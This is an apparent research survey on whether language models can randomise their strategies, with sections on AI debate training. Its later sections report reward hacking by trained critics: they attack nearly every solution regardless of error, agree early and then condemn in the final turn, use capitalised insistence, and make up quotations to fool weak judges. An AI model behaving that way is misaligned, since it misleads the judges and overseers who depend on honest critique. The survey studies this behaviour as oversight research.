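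Raising the temperature always moves the odds between two tokens toward even, whatever mix the game requires, because temperature $T$ turns odds of $a$ to $b$ into $(a/b)^{1/T}$. That is the right direction for Row, whose target is one half, but often the wrong one for Column. If a model already chose Left with the correct probability of 12.5% at $k=8$, a temperature of 2 would raise this to 27%. In Foster's runs without reasoning, raising Gemma 4's temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased its share of Left at $k=8$ from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the target.

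A higher temperature can help when a model gives the more likely answer too much probability. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 cut Qwen3.8's average error on the stated probabilities from 17.6 to 9.1 points. But no single temperature can suit every target, and no temperature can change which token is more likely. Jang and colleagues found targets where the scores of the top two answers differed by 14 nats or more. Getting a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 nats would take a temperature of about 17, while the interface they used allowed at most 2.

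### A random-number tool

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether to call it and how to use the number. When given the probabilities, they called it for nearly every decision and usually chose the named letter if the number was below that letter's probability. The average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Sampling noise alone would produce about 1.3 points for the downloadable models and 2.5 for the commercial ones, so the tool almost completely fixed the models' difficulty in carrying out a given mix.

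In the game, the models also had to select the mix. The table shows how often they used the tool at $k=8$ and what they chose when it was available, along with the opponent's gain averaged over all versions of the game:

| Model | Used the tool, $k=8$ | Top as Row, $k=8$ | Left as Column, $k=8$ | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | | 50% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
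| Haiku | 99% | 55.0% | 10.6% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Luna | 85% | 58.3% | 15.6% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 56% | 73.7% | 8.5% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini | 38% | 78.1% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 2% | 99.0% | 9.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron | 93% | 52.8% | 30.6% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of its decisions at $k=2$, when its prizes favored neither action, but almost never at $k=8$. It could carry out a mix and compute the right one, but it didn't choose to play it.

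Nemotron used the tool in most decisions but still chose Left more than twice as often as it should have. Since it followed stated probabilities accurately with the tool, the error probably lies in the probabilities it selected. The software may have contributed, because Nemotron's chat format deletes earlier reasoning after each draw. The model may therefore have had to recompute any equilibrium it had already computed after seeing the number.

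In an early test, Silva (2024, *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*) found that Mistral v0.3 could state the 50/50 equilibrium of matching pennies but played heads 77.9% of the time, and 81.6% when the prompt told it to play the equilibrium. When Silva asked for code, the model wrote a correct program for a fair coin flip. Silva then changed one payoff so that the model's equilibrium probability of heads became 1/5, but the model again wrote a program for a fair coin flip.

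Whether a model randomizes also depends on the prompt and the opponent. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, had models play a card-like game in which each side uses up seven horses of different speeds, and choosing uniformly among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. In every round, the software suggested a random horse to each model. Stronger models followed these suggestions more often when the prompt said that uniform choice was the equilibrium, but made their own choices against weaker, predictable opponents. This is sensible, since equilibrium play gives up the chance to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Randomness can also come from a model's own text. In *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model wrote a seed and used it to play rock, paper, scissors.

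### What an opponent could gain

The gains in the table are Foster's estimates of exploitability, as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. For each prompt, Foster randomly split the model's replies into two halves, then used the first half to find the single action that would have earned the opponent the most and the second half to measure what that action earned.

Without the split, even a perfect player would look exploitable. If Row chooses by flipping a fair coin ten times, the number of Tops will differ from five by 1.23 on average, so a Column player who picked the better action after seeing all ten choices would appear to gain 8%. This gain would not carry over to new coin flips, so testing the action on fresh replies removes it.

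With the tool available, opponents could gain between 3.9% and 13.7% against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The intervals for Haiku and Luna included zero, but these two models may still be exploitable. Luna's estimate is almost the same as Qwen3.8's, but it comes from a quarter as many replies, so it is less certain. For the commercial models, the test opponent also had only five replies per prompt to learn from. The upper bounds on the gain for an opponent who knew the exact probabilities were 14.3% against Haiku and 18.5% against Luna.

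Nemotron was the most exploitable of the six with the tool, although its choice frequencies were closer to equilibrium than those of Qwen3.8, Gemini and Gemma 4. Its errors helped Row a lot because Row earns $8u$ for playing Top against Left at $k=8$. Nemotron chose Left 30.6% of the time instead of 12.5%, which let Row earn an average of $3.14u$ instead of $1.875u$, a gain of 68%. Gemini almost never chose Left in the same game, which let Row earn $2u$ by playing Bottom, a gain of only 7%. Exploitability therefore has to be calculated from the payoffs, because a model's distance from equilibrium doesn't determine it.

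### Base and aligned models

Instruction training seems to make models more predictable. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained only to predict text, with four versions that had further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Each played 500 ten-round games of rock, paper, scissors. The opponent was a program that read the model's next-token probabilities and played the move that beats the most likely one. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

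| Version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly uniform play | 0 | 0 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 |
| Tulu-SFT (trained on example answers) | −25.4 | −21.3 |
| Tulu-DPO (trained on preferences) | −34.9 | −34.0 |
| Tulu-Full (both, plus reinforcement learning) | −40.1 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 |

The base models did best, but they still lost. Their most likely move typically had a probability near one half instead of one third. The larger Llama-Instruct was almost completely predictable in some rounds. In a second game, hide and seek, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 51.0 and the aligned versions scored between −38.0 and 6.2, compared with 71.4 for uniform play.

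These scores probably understate exploitability, because beating the most likely move isn't always the best reply. Against a player who throws rock 40% of the time, scissors 38% and paper 22%, the program would throw paper and gain an average of 0.02 points a round, while throwing rock would gain 0.16.

Later work on random choices without an opponent found similar results. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the exact probability that models give each answer when asked for a random whole number. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model was further from uniform. When the prompt asked for a number from 1 to 30 and supplied the start of the answer, the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 1.000. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2 after each stage of its training and found that its errors in following a requested distribution grew each time.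 In contrast, extra training on code did not make a Qwen2.5 base model worse at this.

The base models' advantage comes from flatter probabilities, and doesn't show that they understand mixing any better. The equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek is uniform, so flatter probabilities are enough to improve play. For Column in Foster's game at $k=8$, choosing uniformly would be a serious mistake. Jang and colleagues' base models also failed on both of the uneven five-way distributions tested.

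### From one token to a long argument

When a model names its move immediately, its next-token probabilities are its strategy probabilities, apart from small differences such as capitalization. Almost all the entropy is strategy entropy, so West and Potts could measure a model's predictability from a single next-token distribution. This doesn't work when the model reasons first, even if the answer is one letter, because the reasoning almost completely determines that letter. Measuring the strategy then requires resampling whole replies, as it does for debate speeches.

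Besides the problem of grouping speeches into strategies, a debate gives the model no list of possible arguments with their payoffs. A random-number tool would therefore help only after the model had listed its options and assigned them good probabilities. Gemma 4 and Nemotron fell short at that step in a game with just two actions.

Varied prompts could be mistaken for mixing in debate too. For example, if researchers shuffled the evidence, a debater that always built its case on the first piece would seem to mix. But the percentages in these experiments are weak evidence of how a model trained to debate would behave, because Foster's models received no reward for winning and none had practiced against an opponent that learned from their choices.

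## Mixing with almost no token entropy

In the matching-pennies experiments, a random-number tool let models carry out mixed strategies that they couldn't unaided. A model can also write its own random number and compute its choice from it. The randomness is then in the tokens of that number, and the token for the choice can be completely predictable from the text before it.

### Writing a seed and computing a choice

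Misaki and Akiba propose this method in *String Seed of Thought*. They prompt the model to write a complex random string, work out its choice using the whole string, and then answer. The model picks the calculation. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose heads or tails with equal probability and wrote a 32-character string starting with "7fG2#kL9". It counted 13 characters with odd ASCII codes, so the sum of all the codes was odd, which meant tails under its own rule.

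For uneven probabilities, the model often used a calculation that also depends on the order of the characters. To choose heads with probability 30%, it started from 0 and, for each character in turn, multiplied the running number by 256, added the character's code and kept the last two digits. The final number was 29, which meant heads because it was below 30.

Misaki and Akiba tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on two tasks, collecting 100 answers at a time and comparing the answer frequencies with a target distribution. One task had a 30/70 target, and the other had nine options, one with a target probability of 36% and the rest with 8% each. The table shows the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and target percentages.

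| Model | 30/70, no seed | 30/70, with seed | Nine options, no seed | Nine options, with seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 10.8 | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7 | 6.2 | 63.8 | 24.5 |
| o4-mini | 28.0 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 14.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6 | 4.5 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 45.8 | 13.7 |
| Random-number generator | | 4.0 | | 12.8 |

The last row comes from ordinary software and shows how much error to expect from chance in 100 draws. GPT-4o's distance of 30.0 means it gave the more likely answer every time. With a seed, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the software. The other three improved but remained further off.

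The method also worked against programs built to find patterns. In rock, paper, scissors, a model that wrote seeds played 100-game matches against ten of these programs, and its average score was close to zero. It scored lower when told to play the equilibrium without a seed. The programs had access to all previous moves but the model had access to none, so it couldn't have balanced its moves by alternating between them, as some models did in matching pennies.

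### Why an imperfect seed can be good enough

The characters don't have to be evenly distributed, because adding up their codes cancels most of the bias between odd and even. If each code is odd with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the sum of two codes is even with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$, and the sum of four with probability 0.5008.

Misaki and Akiba prove a general bound for this method. Let $M$ be the number of options, assumed to be prime, and let the model choose by the remainder when it divides the sum of $n$ independent codes by $M$. The distance of the choice from uniform is then at most

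$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from uniform of the $i$-th code's own remainder. If every $d_i$ is below one half by some fixed margin, the bound shrinks exponentially with the length of the string. For two options it is exact. Even if each code were odd 90% of the time, a 32-character string would give heads and tails probabilities within 0.04 percentage points of 50%.

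A language model's characters aren't independent, since it generates each one based on the earlier ones. Misaki and Akiba checked pairs of characters up to three positions apart in 5,000 strings and found little dependence. But every pair could still look independent even if a model always picked its last character to make the total even. A second theorem allows for dependence, but it requires drawing the calculation at random from a suitable family, and the models selected their own methods instead. The measured frequencies are therefore better evidence than the theorems that the method works.

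The method can fail when the model uses only part of its string. On the fair coin, 947 of 1,000 strings by QwQ-32B started with a 7. This did no harm when the model used the whole string, but 50 responses used only the first character. In 45 of them that character was a 7, and those 45 produced 43 tails and 2 heads. Small models can also get the calculation wrong. Qwen3-1.7B was much further from 50/50 with a seed than without one.

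Longer strings give the model more randomness but also more arithmetic. On the nine-option task, DeepSeek-R1's distance from the target was 45 points with 8 characters, 14 with 24 characters and 26 with 128. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise from 14 to 26 to calculation errors.

A string can also look random and still be predictable. At temperature zero, a model's strings became harder to compress when the model reasoned longer. But anyone who ran the same model on the same prompt could in principle get the same strings, and so the same choices.

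### Entropy given the seed and over fresh runs

Suppose a debater can attack either the opponent's premise or its source. It privately writes four letters, each "a" with probability 0.6 or "b" with probability 0.4. It attacks the premise if the number of b's is even and the source if the number is odd. That choice fully determines the remaining 396 tokens.

| Next token | Entropy of the token (nats) | Uncertainty about the attack before the token (nats) |
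|---|---|---|
| First letter | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| Second letter | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| Third letter | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| Fourth letter | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Word announcing the attack | 0 | 0 |

The text has a total entropy of 2.69 nats, or 0.007 nats per token. Of this total, 0.69 nats is strategy entropy. The other 2.00 nats count as wording entropy, because eight different seeds lead to each attack.

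The word that announces the attack has zero entropy given the whole context, which includes the seed. Over fresh runs from the debate question, the same word is split almost evenly between the two attacks. In symbols, if $C$ is the choice of attack and $x$ is the situation before the seed,

$$H(C\mid x,\text{seed}) = 0, \qquad H(C\mid x) = 0.69 .$$

Resampling only the speech after the seed would therefore hide the mix, just as resampling only the text after the first sentence hides it for a debater that picks its argument in that sentence. Looking for an uncertain token where the debater names its attack would also miss the mix.

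An opponent that reads the seed before it has to act can compute the debater's attack. If it sees only three of the seed's four letters, it can guess the attack correctly 60% of the time. If the seed stays private, it can guess correctly no more than half the time, even if it knows the debater's method and probabilities.

The seed can also come from outside the model. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with a random string in front of each example. These models gave varied outputs even when they always took the most probable token. Every token then has zero entropy given the prompt, so the system mixes only if each run gets a new string that the opponent doesn't know.

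One of Nagarajan and colleagues' tasks was to name two children of the same parent in a graph, and then the parent. The model had to settle on a parent before writing either child. On such tasks, random strings worked about as well as sampling at a higher temperature, and sometimes better. They conjecture that it is easier for a model to draw one plan and follow it than to compute, at each token, a distribution that averages over all possible plans.

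### One draw at the start or a draw at each move

A player has perfect recall if it remembers everything it has seen and done. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that such a player can in principle replace one random draw over complete plans with separate random draws at each move, without changing the probability of any outcome, whatever its opponents do.

The separate draws have to take earlier moves into account. If the player would have drawn plan $k$ with probability $w_k$, then after the history $h$ it should make the move $a$ with probability

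$$b(a\mid h)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,P_k(h)\,\pi_k(a\mid h)}{\sum_k w_k\,P_k(h)} .$$

Here $\pi_k(a\mid h)$ is the probability of the move under plan $k$, and $P_k(h)$ is the probability that plan $k$ would have made the player's own earlier moves. Suppose a debater has two equally likely plans, one about cost and one about safety, each with an opening and a matching rebuttal. The debater can pick the opening at random with equal probability. If it opens on cost, the safety plan has $P_k(h)=0$, so the debater rebuts on cost with certainty.

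A language model already samples this way, since the probability of each token depends on the text so far. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that a transformer has perfect recall if its context covers the whole game, but not if the context is cut short.

Deleting private reasoning between turns can have the same effect. Suppose the debater picks exhibit A or B with equal probability and gives it to the judge in a sealed envelope before its opening. The opening is the same either way, but the rebuttal has to rely on the exhibit in the envelope. If the choice was recorded only in the deleted reasoning, the debater has to draw again, and an independent second draw matches the first only half the time. Always choosing A would guarantee a match, but the opponent could prepare for it.

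Suppose the opponent prepares for one exhibit, and the debater wins if its rebuttal matches the envelope and the opponent prepared for the other exhibit. A debater that remembers its draw wins half the time. A debater that forgets it submits A with some probability $p$ and independently relies on A in the rebuttal with some probability $r$. It wins with probability $pr$ if the opponent prepared for B, and $(1-p)(1-r)$ if the opponent prepared for A. The smaller of these is at most 1/4, so forgetting the draw halves the debater's guaranteed chance of winning.

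Deletion does no harm in the cost-and-safety example, because the debater can infer its plan from its own opening. Deletion matters only when a later move must match something that can't be inferred from the visible text.

Chat systems commonly delete a model's reasoning after each turn. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences with a game in which the model picks a secret word and the player guesses letters. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a specific word that fit the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the alternatives.

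Depending on the model, models passed in 2 to 12% of games without their earlier reasoning and in 82 to 98% when they kept all of it. A short private note, which the model rewrote every turn, worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning, with a pass rate of 76 to 100%. Results varied more when the secret was a patient's illness. Qwen3-32B passed at most 20% of the time with any method, and it often revealed the illness when it had no private memory.

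Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model can't keep a consistent secret if it sees only the public conversation. If two words fit the clues so far, some guess requires different answers for them, but the model's answer has the same probabilities whichever word is the secret. The proof assumes that one particular word is the secret from the start. Kuhn's theorem implies that, in a single conversation, a model without a fixed word can answer with exactly the same probabilities as one that keeps a word throughout. At each guess, it can draw a new word from those that still fit, using their original relative probabilities, and answer for that word. Comparing separate branches of the conversation would reveal the difference, because the model may draw a different word in each. A debate protocol that questioned separate copies of a debater would reveal it too.

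### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model always takes the token with the highest score, yet the same prompt often produces different text. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the last digit of the sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order can depend on which requests the server processes together, and that a tiny difference can change the top token when two scores are nearly tied.

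Horace He analyzed the problem in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the main cause is that the number of requests in a batch varies with server load. *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the post, reports that 1,000 runs of one Qwen3 model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical when the software added numbers in the same order regardless of the batch.

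Eighty different texts may all use the same strategy and differ only in wording. But if two arguments have nearly equal scores at the token that selects between them, rounding can determine the strategy. How often each strategy appears then depends on how close the scores are and how busy the server is, not on the probabilities that the game calls for.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the computation can be deterministic once the batch is fixed. In that case, an opponent with the model, the prompt and the composition of the batch could reproduce the text exactly. Without knowing the batch, an opponent could still run the model in many batches and prepare for the few outputs that appeared.

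Software that removes this variation is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed reproducible output cut the server's speed by 56% for every request in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version.

LMSYS's software also lets users set the seed of the random-number generator that picks tokens at temperatures above zero. The prompt and seed then determine the whole text, including any random string the model writes. An opponent with the same model, software, prompt and seed could therefore compute the debater's choice in advance, even if it never saw the string.

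### Mixing over training checkpoints

A mix can also consist of several saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, that each play a pure strategy. Fictitious play, a classic method for learning games, produces such a mix. At every step, each player adopts the best reply to the opponent's average play so far.

Garrido-Merchán ran it on matching pennies for 20,000 steps. Each player chose heads or tails with certainty at every step, so a checkpoint from any step has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in a game where the winner gets 1 point from the loser. But each player chose heads in 50.25% of all steps, and a player who chose heads with that probability would have an exploitability of 0.005.

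This benefit requires drawing a checkpoint at random before each game. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, notes that the average policy in fictitious play is equivalent to weighting every earlier best reply equally. Using the checkpoints in training order would not work, because the players repeat the same move in longer and longer runs, so an opponent who saw the last move could usually predict the next.

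An opponent that knows which checkpoint is playing can predict it completely. If a checkpoint is drawn secretly before each game, the opponent can learn only how often each one plays. If one checkpoint plays a whole series, the first game may reveal which one it is. Deploying only the final checkpoint removes the mix.

Drawing a checkpoint at random also solves the problem of lost reasoning. Suppose one checkpoint always uses exhibit A, another always uses B, and a coin flip decides which of them plays the whole debate. The rebuttal always matches the envelope, even if the software deletes the reasoning in between, and the debater again wins half the time.

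Averaging the two checkpoints' probabilities at each move would lose this advantage. The averaged model would submit A half the time and, independently, rely on A half the time. When the earlier moves are visible, the formula from Kuhn's theorem makes the choices depend on each other again by giving more weight to the checkpoints that would have made those moves.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes another way to get the mix into one model. One network learns to find good replies, and a second learns to imitate the player's own average behavior over training. The second network can then mix by itself, with the randomness in its action probabilities.

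## What debate experiments show about mixing

Debate experiments usually measure how often the judge picks the right answer, or how often a trained debater gives it. None of the experiments below measured strategy entropy or exploitability, so the evidence about mixing comes from transcripts, win rates and repeated samples that researchers collected for other purposes.

### Noise as a way to find an equilibrium

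*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason for adding randomness to debate. It models debate as a repeated two-player game. A player's regret is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the total payoff the player got. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

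Standard methods for keeping regret low store a weight for every action, which is impossible when any speech is a possible action. In a talk on the same work, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) estimated that a debate has at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, many of which mean the same thing. The method therefore relies on an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far. In debate, the language model would act as the oracle.

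An exact oracle isn't enough. A player who simply follows it is predictable to anyone who knows the history, and an earlier result that Chen and colleagues cite rules out any efficient algorithm that does well in every large game with exact replies alone. A noisy oracle solves the problem by adding a random bonus to each action before it picks the best:

$$a = \arg\max_i\,(\eta R_i + v_i).$$

Here $R_i$ is the total that action $i$ would have earned so far, $\eta$ sets how much past payoffs count, and $v_i$ is a separate random draw for each action. If the draws come from a Gumbel distribution, the oracle picks action $i$ with probability

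$$\frac{e^{\eta R_i}}{\sum_k e^{\eta R_k}} .$$

The noisy oracle uses the softmax formula with past payoffs in place of token scores. Suppose two arguments would have earned 10 and 9 points so far, and $\eta$ is 0.5. The exact oracle always returns the first argument, while the noisy one returns it 62% of the time. The noisy oracle therefore plays a mixed strategy over whole speeches.

With $N$ actions and $T$ rounds, this method keeps expected regret on the order of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Chen and colleagues prove that the guarantee extends to internal regret, which is what a player could have gained by replacing one action with another wherever they used it. The logarithm makes huge games manageable in principle, but they still take many rounds. For $2^{1000}$ actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, regret per round falls to about 0.1 only after roughly 70,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.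 Hazan said in the talk that the algorithm was not yet practical.

### Random words instead of random arguments

Chen and colleagues then tested whether noise helps in real debates. The debaters and the judge were all copies of gpt-3.5-turbo. They debated 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and only the debaters could read the passage. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Each debate lasted up to five rounds, and after each round the judge stated a probability for each answer.

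In the control condition, every model always took its most probable token. The other conditions added noise in these ways:

- Debater sampling: the debaters wrote at a temperature of 0.8.
- Reward noise: each debater saw the judge's probabilities with its own random error, which had a standard deviation of 0.2.
- Combined: the debaters had both kinds of noise.

All three conditions produced more correct verdicts than the control, but only the combined condition differed significantly ($p=0.045$, one-tailed). A standard correction for three comparisons would require $p$ below 0.017, so this is weak evidence that noise helped.

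Even a large improvement wouldn't show that the debaters mixed. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total, by the same formula as above. But these scores measure how likely each token is to come next, not how well an argument has done against the opponent. The resulting randomness could affect only the wording, as it does for Debater A in the first section.

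Reward noise doesn't match the theorem either, because the theorem requires a separate random bonus for every action, while a debater in this experiment saw one shifted number per round. Adding the same amount to every action's total doesn't change which action is best. The shifted number can still change the speech because it changes the prompt, much like the random strings that Nagarajan and colleagues put before their examples.

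The theorem's noise is also biased toward arguments with more possible wordings, because each speech gets its own random bonus and more wordings mean more chances of a high one. An entropy bonus creates the same bias, but in the theorem the accumulated payoffs eventually outweigh it.

The published transcripts suggest that sampling may have helped for a simpler reason, by reducing repetition and so giving the judge more evidence. In the control debate, both debaters quoted the same sentence about expense-account lunches in each of the last three rounds and barely changed their speeches. With sampling, debaters on the same question brought up clothing allowances, interest-free home loans and a \$500,000 conference. This variety appeared between rounds of one debate, whereas mixing would require different choices when the same round is run again. The debaters also took turns and saw each other's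 speeches, so they had little reason to be unpredictable.

### A critic that almost always attacks

By 2026, researchers were training debaters with reinforcement learning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare their runs with a smaller set from the same year. In both sets, a proposer solves a competition mathematics problem, a critic responds, and a weaker model that doesn't learn judges whether the solution is correct.

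The smaller runs used Qwen3-30B-A3B for the debaters and either Llama 3.1 8B or, in some runs, the stronger Qwen model as the judge. The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, accuracy after debate training fell between the results of training without a critic and training directly on correct answers. But the judge also rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to attack almost everything harshly, whether or not it had found an error. In a longer version with a rebuttal, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right and then condemned it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

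Kenton and colleagues saw a similar change in stance with stronger models. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on correct answers. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. It ended up behaving the same way whether its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or give the strongest evidence against them.

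The critic's reward explains this. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes against the proposer. Conceding a correct solution earns the critic almost nothing, while an unfounded attack that sways one of the eight votes earns 0.125. Always attacking is therefore the best response to this judge, and the critic has no reason to mix attacks with concessions.

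Constant attacks would be less effective against a judge that could learn. Suppose a critic attacks 98% of wrong solutions and 95% of correct ones. An attack alone should then raise the odds that the solution is wrong by a factor of only 1.03. If the critic attacked just 5% of correct solutions, the factor would be about 20. A frozen judge never learns to discount the attacks, so they can become uninformative without reducing the critic's reward.

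In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques that used bold and capital letters to insist on a catastrophic flaw. In preliminary runs without a length limit on critiques, the critic fooled the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They value the critic only as a source of training signal, since they keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment. A critic can provide useful training signal even if its stance is completely predictable.

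### Which flaw to attack

If we label each strategy as either "attack" or "concede", the late critics play a nearly pure strategy. A critic that concedes 1% of the time has a strategy entropy of only 0.06 nats, no matter how much its wording varies.

But "attack" can cover many strategies, because a critic can object to different steps or invent different errors. Kenton and colleagues found that critics mainly pointed out skipped steps or unsupported claims, or objected to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed instead, for example by making up quotations from the solution.

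These descriptions don't show whether the critic mixes. It might complain about ambiguity on every vaguely worded problem and about skipped steps on all the others, which would be a pure strategy on each problem. The smaller runs don't settle this either, because their results describe the critic's typical behavior without including how often it makes each objection over repeated responses to the same solution.

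The critic also chooses which steps of the solution to check, and transcripts of the visible debate don't record that choice. It reads the solution in a private chain of thought before it writes, and it may not be able to check every step. A proposer that learned which steps the critic usually skips could put weak reasoning there, as in the three-step proof game. The critic might then need to vary which steps it checks, even if it always attacks. Finding out whether it does would require labels for the private reasoning as well as the critique.

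The rebuttal in the smaller runs doesn't give the critic another reason to mix, because the critic reads it before making the final attack. The critic may still benefit from hiding that attack by agreeing early on, because the proposer then has less to respond to.

The same project also tried games in which each debater proposed an answer and could choose which one to defend. The debaters often gave essentially the same solution, then agreed or argued about minor details. Two copies of a model would be expected to do this if each gives its best answer. If two copies answer the same question independently and agree 90% of the time, one answer must have a probability of at least 90%. But the project didn't report an agreement rate, and a high rate wouldn't show whether the common answer was a good strategy or a shared mistake.

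### Looking for cycles

When no pure strategy is stable, training can cycle. Each player learns to beat the other's current strategy, as paper replaces rock and scissors then replaces paper. To look for such cycles, Kenton and colleagues paired saved versions of the proposer with critics from the same point in training, from 5% of the run earlier, and from 5% later.

The proposer kept improving against a fixed critic for about the first 40% of the run, and the critic improved against a fixed proposer for about the first 25%. After that, the experiment showed no consistent progress and no clear cycles. The results are some evidence against a slow cycle, in which newer critics would keep beating slightly older proposers.

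Stable win rates don't show what the players settled on, because they would look the same if both players had reached pure strategies, if both were mixing, or if learning had stalled. The test could also miss a cycle that takes about 5% of the run to complete, because the players would be back at the same strategies by the next comparison. Cycles on separate problems could cancel out in the average.

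In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report a more pessimistic result for prover–estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. They write that the players converged to degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator or convey no information, but their measurements give little support for this.

The main experiment used two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions from QuALITY. Training lasted at most 100 iterations, with three debates per claim, and updated the prover only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times. The prover's KL divergence from its starting version stayed almost flat, so it hadn't converged to a new strategy, degenerate or otherwise. Its average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have behaved in much the same way.

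The estimator did little better. Its accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied widely throughout training. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter run, it gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, but these are judgments about the claims, not a mixed strategy.

Guan and Hou argue that the failures come from how gradient-based training interacts with the game's incentives, not from the scale of the experiment. But the prover often divided its claims into parts that had little to do with the original claim, and the labels used to reward both players were noisy. They also list small models and shallow debates among the experiment's limitations. Runs with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models showed no clear learning either, though the largest lasted only 120 iterations. Because these models failed to learn the game under this setup, the experiment provides little evidence about whether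 models that did learn it would mix.

### Fifty critiques of the same solution

Repeated sampling shows more directly which strategies a debater has available. A 2026 study by the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many speeches and selecting those that the judge scored best. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The questions covered programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles. For the main results, the judge was a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, which read the debate and estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

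The selection method is best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ speeches from the pool and keeps the one with the best score. If the pool has $M$ critiques and $k=M$ is the most effective, best-of-$n$ selects critique $k$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{M}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{M}\right)^n .$$

With 50 critiques and $n=1$, every critique is equally likely and the entropy over them is 3.91 nats. With $n=10$, the most effective critique has an 18% chance of being selected and the entropy falls to 2.51 nats. As $n$ grows further, the probability of selecting that critique approaches 1. The simulated critic therefore approaches a pure strategy by construction, so the study can't show whether a trained critic would mix.

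In one example from the pool, a proposed program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. Two critiques tested the formula on the same small case, a center with two branches of length one, where it gives 6. The first critique also calculated 6 but dismissed the match as a coincidence. The second calculated 4 and called the case a counterexample. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after the first critique and 0% after the second.

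The correct value is 5, which counts one step to the first endpoint, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other. The second critique contained a real counterexample, but its own figure was wrong. Both critiques used the same line of attack, and their scores differed because of a calculation. Grouping critiques only by score would put these two in different strategies and treat luck with arithmetic as a strategic choice.

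Selecting stronger critiques made little difference to the proposer's accuracy overall. On the programming and proof tasks, most of the benefit came from having a critic at all. A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post found that averaging the judge's score over many unselected critiques helped a lot, while selecting the strongest usually added little. Averaging reduces noise in the score, so varied critiques can improve training even when no opponent is trying to predict them.

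The pool can't show how often a critic would concede, because the critic's prompts didn't allow conceding. It can also lack strategies that are rare before training but could become common through reinforcement learning.

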